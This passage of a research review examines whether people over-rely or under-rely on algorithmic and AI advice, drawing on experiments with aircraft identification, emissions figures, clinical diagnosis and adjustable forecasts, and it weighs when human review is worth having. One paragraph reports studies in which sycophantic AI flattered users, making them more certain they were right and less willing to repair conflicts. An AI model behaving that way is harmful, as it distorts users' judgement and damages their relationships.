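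People are sometimes right to believe that an algorithm cannot learn, as in the 2015 experiments, where the model was a fixed formula. But a fixed formula that is already more accurate is still the better choice unless the human improves enough to overtake it, which is unlikely within ten forecasts.

People might also dislike algorithms regardless of how well they perform. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, offers a model that separates this dislike from beliefs about ability. Suppose someone has to judge an answer and knows whether it came from a human or an algorithm. They combine what they believe about the source with what they can see of the answer's quality. In simplified notation, their bias against the algorithm is

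*wb* + *k*,

where *b* is how much better they believe humans are on average, *w* is the weight they give to this belief instead of to the answer itself, and *k* is their extra dislike of using an algorithm. The clearer the answer's quality, the smaller *w* becomes. For example, if *b* is 10 points and *k* is 5, the bias is 13 points when *w* is 0.8 but only 6 when *w* is 0.1. If people could see the quality perfectly, the part due to beliefs would vanish and only the dislike would remain.

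Antoniou tested this with 349 people in the UK in March 2025. Participants judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct, and earned £0.50 for each accurate judgement. They all saw the same answers to a given question, but Antoniou told some that the answers came from economists, some that they came from AI chatbots, and some nothing about the source. One set of questions had clear mathematical answers, while the other required more judgement, so beliefs about the source should have mattered more there.

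The labels made no significant difference on either set, so there was no aversion for the model to explain. Participants may have had neither bias, or two opposite biases may have cancelled out. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, because each labelled group had fewer than 70 people. For the mathematical questions, Antoniou could rule out only differences larger than 1.5 "net votes" (answers judged correct minus answers judged incorrect), or three-quarters of an answer out of five.

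The evidence of dislike is better where people can judge quality directly. Irlenbusch describes a study by Friedrichsen and colleagues (2026) in which listeners valued AI-generated music as much as human-made music until they learned its origin. Their appreciation and willingness to pay then fell sharply. They had already heard the music, so doubts about the AI's ability can hardly explain the drop.

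An average can hide differences in taste, however. Lane and colleagues (2025) found that people were on average willing to pay almost the same for human and AI art. Those who viewed technology positively paid more for work they knew to be AI-made, while those hostile to AI had a stronger preference for human work. Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *In Praise of Computation*, similarly found people about equally divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm in various settings. Many were won over after learning something about the algorithm, but many others did not change their minds.

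### Preference is not warranted reliance

The main objection to using the meta-analyses to assess the over-trust thesis is that they mostly measure which source people prefer, not whether reliance is warranted. The average preference for the human over the AI (−0.21) would be a serious mistake if the AI were much better, and sensible caution if it were worse. The meta-analyses combine both situations, and they include matters of taste, such as music and restaurants, where there is no correct answer.

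Irlenbusch likewise argues that researchers should ask whether reliance is warranted instead of whether people like or dislike algorithms, and surveys evidence of both over-reliance and under-reliance. For example, Chevrier and colleagues (2024) found algorithm appreciation in the form of over-reliance: people were more likely to follow poor advice when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human, and earned less as a result. In the experiment by Logg and colleagues that compared actual with ideal weights, people showed algorithm appreciation but still gave the algorithm's advice less weight than they should have.

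Under-reliance and over-reliance on algorithms can have the same cause. Diecidue and colleagues (2026) found that people may not respond enough to changes in the probability that a machine's prediction is right. Someone who relies on every system to about the same degree will rely too little on the good ones and too much on the bad ones. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in their pooled data. People accepted AI much more readily when they perceived it as more capable than humans, but the reliability of its results made no detectable difference.

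People can have good reasons other than accuracy to accept or reject a system. *Just Because We Can, Doesn’t Mean We Should* argues that people may refuse algorithmic decisions because of their values, and that researchers have too often attributed such refusals to bias. For instance, a person might want a human to decide on a prison sentence even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better. This objection is weaker when a supervisor only has to catch factual errors.

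### Advice from generative AI

Recent experiments suggest that people are fairly willing to take advice from generative AI. Antoniou's participants treated answers from chatbots the same way as answers from economists, even though people usually prefer human experts to AI. In the 2026 experiment on charitable donations, people preferred ChatGPT's advice to another person's.

The older reluctance persists. In a field experiment by Xu and colleagues (2026) on a truck-sharing platform, reported by Irlenbusch, drivers' response rates fell by 11% when a voice chatbot disclosed at the start of the conversation that it was an AI. Hüholt and Szech (2026), however, found that people delegated moral choices to AI more often than to another person, apparently because this let them shift responsibility. Li and colleagues had found lower acceptance of AI in moral matters. The two findings may differ because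 people avoid AI when they want a good moral decision but use it when they want to escape blame.

Chatbots also complicate the self-confidence explanation. If people reject algorithms partly because they are attached to their own opinions, that reason does not apply to an AI that agrees with them. Irlenbusch cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026) in which sycophantic AI (AI that flatters users or tells them what they want to hear) made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair conflicts with others. Weight on advice cannot measure this influence, because it is undefined when the advice matches the person's first opinion.

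These experiments did not test whether people abandon generative AI after seeing it err, as participants in the 2015 study abandoned the forecasting model. Those participants saw the right answer after every forecast, which made each error obvious. Chatbot users often get no such feedback, and Irlenbusch warns that the fluency of large language models can obscure their errors. Users will not lose confidence in a system because of mistakes they do not notice.

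## Do people who supervise algorithms follow them too much or too little?

To find out whether people follow algorithms too much or too little, researchers have to give the same people both right and wrong advice and record what they do with each. Most of the studies in the meta-analyses did not do this. Experiments that come closer to this design find that people both follow wrong advice and reject right advice, in proportions that depend on the task and on how the researchers count errors.

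### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. Participants practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave a first answer, received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then switch. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its recommendation was right.

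They also scored each person's background in AI, meaning their knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimate that people with the least background switched after 20% of AI recommendations, those with a moderate background after 25%, and those with the most after 16%. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this view, a little knowledge of AI leads to automation bias and more knowledge corrects it.

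The curve is weak evidence for this, because it counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. The fall from 25% to 16% could mean that people accepted fewer errors, refused more good advice, or both. An appendix has more relevant evidence about people who had done badly in practice. Among those with the least AI background, switching after AI advice corrected an answer about as often as it spoiled one. Among those with the most, nearly 70% of these switches were corrections.

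In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted both errors in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Counted trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
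| Did not follow right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Across all the counted trials, under-reliance was five times as common as over-reliance among the public and eleven times as common among the cadets. These ratios depend partly on how often the advice was wrong, because over-reliance is possible only in trials with wrong advice. In those trials, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores, the public followed the advice 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%.

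The under-reliance figures have a more serious problem. The paper describes the count as covering only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals in the table are close to the number of times participants would have received any AI advice. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so over five easy rounds each, the 236 cadets would have received it about 524 times in total and the 702 members of the public about 1,560 times. Advice that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers should contradict the first answer in only about half of those cases. The counts therefore probably include trials in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer and the participant had no reason to switch. If so, much of the 44–45% is not under-reliance. The rates of 8.3% and 18.2% would also be too low, because people whose wrong first answer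 matched the wrong advice could not switch to it.

Even genuine refusals do not necessarily show distrust of algorithms, since people ignored human advice about as often. The switching rate among cadets was 6.5% with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice. Among the public, it was 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Overall switching is about twice as high in the paper's summary tables, so the comparison between AI and human advice is more reliable than the rates themselves. The paper does not separate correct from incorrect human advice.

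It is also doubtful that people should have relied more on this AI. Its advice was right about half the time on a two-way question, which is no better than chance. The cadets had identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice and would have done best to ignore it, but they could not have known this because they knew only how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They switched almost twice as often for the well-tested adviser, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible in general, although in this experiment it was no more accurate.

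### Checking an AI's suggestions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a larger experiment from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that people correct an AI less often when correcting it takes effort. The researchers showed 2,784 online participants ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure "according to the AI" that the researchers had written themselves. Participants judged whether each figure was right, and half of them also had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one. The researchers scored the last seven tables, in which four figures were wrong and three were right.

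People who had to supply the correct value rejected fewer figures. They therefore accepted more wrong figures, as the Safety Report notes, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people without this requirement, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics.

The researchers had surveyed 1,230 of the participants about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more of its errors. The sceptics overturned more correct figures but were more accurate overall. That advantage depends on the test, in which most of the scored figures were wrong. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the sceptics would have had many more correct figures to overturn and could easily have done worse than those who viewed AI favourably.

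Early errors by the AI made no clear difference to how well participants performed afterwards. Its first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the other half. Participants had to spot the errors themselves, unlike those in the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion.

Many of the participants' mistakes had little to do with trust in AI. Participants caught 82% of figures with errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke one of the accounting rules in the instructions. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction. Reviewers who lack the knowledge to check an answer can accept a wrong one or reject a right one, whatever they think of AI.

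### Professionals

Online participants may also care less about a task than people who do it for a living. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI systems that explain their output, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none.

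The review suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI properly. This is plausible, but thirteen is a small number of studies, and simply counting them ignores how large and well designed each one was. A bonus for accuracy did not help in Beck's experiment, but it was only £0.75 and went only to the most accurate 10%.

Experts can still rely too much on algorithms. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, based on real ones. For each case, the clinicians decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any or all of which could be present. They completed three cases unaided and then six with help from an AI.

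The main analysis covers decisions on which the AI's prediction was nearly always wrong. Clinicians got 62% of these right without the predictions and 50% right with them. With the predictions, they treated 55% of the cases that needed no treatment, up from 40%, and missed 41% of the necessary treatments, up from 31%. Accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 10 among physicians, though the study was too small to test this difference properly.

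When the AI was wrong, the clinicians still made the right decision about half the time, so they did not simply defer to it. Without the AI, they would have got about 38% of these decisions wrong, so its bad predictions added about 12 errors per 100 such decisions. If we counted every error that matched the AI's, we would blame over-reliance for about 50.

The analysis focuses on wrong predictions, so it cannot show whether the clinicians also ignored correct ones or whether the AI helped them overall. Some professionals do discount advice, as the national security staff did in the 2019 experiments.

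### When is a reviewer worth having?

Suppose a system chooses between two options and is right in 900 of 1,000 decisions. A reviewer accepts 80% of its wrong answers and rejects 10% of its right ones:

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 | 80 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 90 |
| Total errors | 100 | 170 |
| Cost if an accepted wrong answer costs 10 and a rejected right answer costs 1 | 1,000 | 890 |

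The reviewer corrects 20 errors and introduces 90. If all errors are equally harmful, the system would do better alone. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, review reduces the total harm by 11%. Review makes no net difference if accepting a wrong answer is 4.5 times as harmful (90/20).

The tenfold difference in harm may not apply to every decision. Suppose the system inspects aircraft parts and its only errors are passing faulty ones. When a reviewer needlessly rejects a part the system correctly passed, the airline pays for another inspection. But the reviewer might also overrule a correct fault warning, which is as dangerous as accepting a wrong pass. If more than 12 of the 90 needless rejections overrule correct warnings, review does more harm than good. To judge whether oversight is worthwhile, we need to know which right answers people reject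 as well as how many.

### Letting people modify the output

People are much more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to their 2015 paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to forecast students' percentiles on a mathematics test. The participants could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

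In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts. That share rose to 71% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and was 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate, mainly because more of them used the model.

Letting people slightly adjust a model's forecasts is a remedy for under-reliance. The experiments did not measure whether people caught the model's worst forecasts, and someone who can move a forecast by only two percentiles cannot fix one that is wrong by 30. This is a problem for human oversight, because a token power to intervene may make people accept a system without giving them a real check on it.

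Greater freedom to intervene did not reliably improve accuracy. In a version with the airline passenger task, people who could change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount chose to use the model more often than people who could not change any (77% against 47%), but their forecasts were no more accurate. People who saw every forecast and could use it as they liked were more accurate than both groups.

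*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect when 280 people forecast hourly bicycle rentals. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% of those who could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles. On average, human changes made the forecasts worse. People who could change the forecasts freely missed by an average of 100 bicycles, while the model missed by about 80. But 68 participants beat the model, and all but one of them had access to its forecasts, so some people evidently added useful judgement.

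### Transparency and withheld predictions

Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants charts of how the model used the weather, the time of day and other information. The charts did not significantly change how many participants chose the model (63.9% with the charts and 60.2% without). The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Information about when an AI is likely to be wrong seems more useful than its answers alone. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge whether individuals earned more than $80,000. Most had help from an AI that was right in 80% of cases (32 of 40). People scored 78% without the AI and 79% when they saw only its answers. Those who also saw how confident the AI was in each answer scored 82.5%, and those who saw how accurate it had been for similar individuals scored 81.5%.

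Both displays made people more likely to follow right advice and less likely to follow wrong advice with a low score, but also more likely to follow wrong advice with a high score. The researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the AI's errors had misleadingly high scores. In practice, the benefit would depend on how closely a system's confidence matches its accuracy, and people would find errors with high scores harder to catch.

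A system could instead withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tried this with about half of their clinicians, who saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the suspect predictions. Their accuracy on these decisions was 55%, compared with 50% for clinicians who saw the predictions and 62% for clinicians working unaided. Unnecessary treatment returned to roughly its unaided level, but clinicians still missed 42% of necessary treatments, compared with 31% when unaided. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it was not. For these patients, missing a necessary treatment may be more harmful than giving an unnecessary one.

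This test was also unusually favourable, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would have to choose which to hide without knowing the diagnoses.

### Training and the design of the task

Beck and colleagues recommend having one group of people judge an AI's suggestions and another supply the corrections, so that rejecting a suggestion makes no extra work for the person judging it. Their results imply that this would catch more errors but also lead people to reject more correct suggestions. It therefore suits tasks in which accepting a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

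Training might help people distinguish good advice from bad. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and decision-making helps explain why the cadets followed less wrong advice than the public, but they acknowledge they cannot prove this. The cadets differed from the public in other ways and took the test three years after the public did. Within the study, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for other differences, which weakens the case that knowledge of AI protected the cadets.

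Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before lost slightly less accuracy when the AI was wrong than those who hadn't (9 percentage points against 12), and they coped much better when it gave no prediction. But they were also older and more likely to be physicians, so experience with the tools may not be the reason. In Skitka's experiment with student crews, which tested training more directly, training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.
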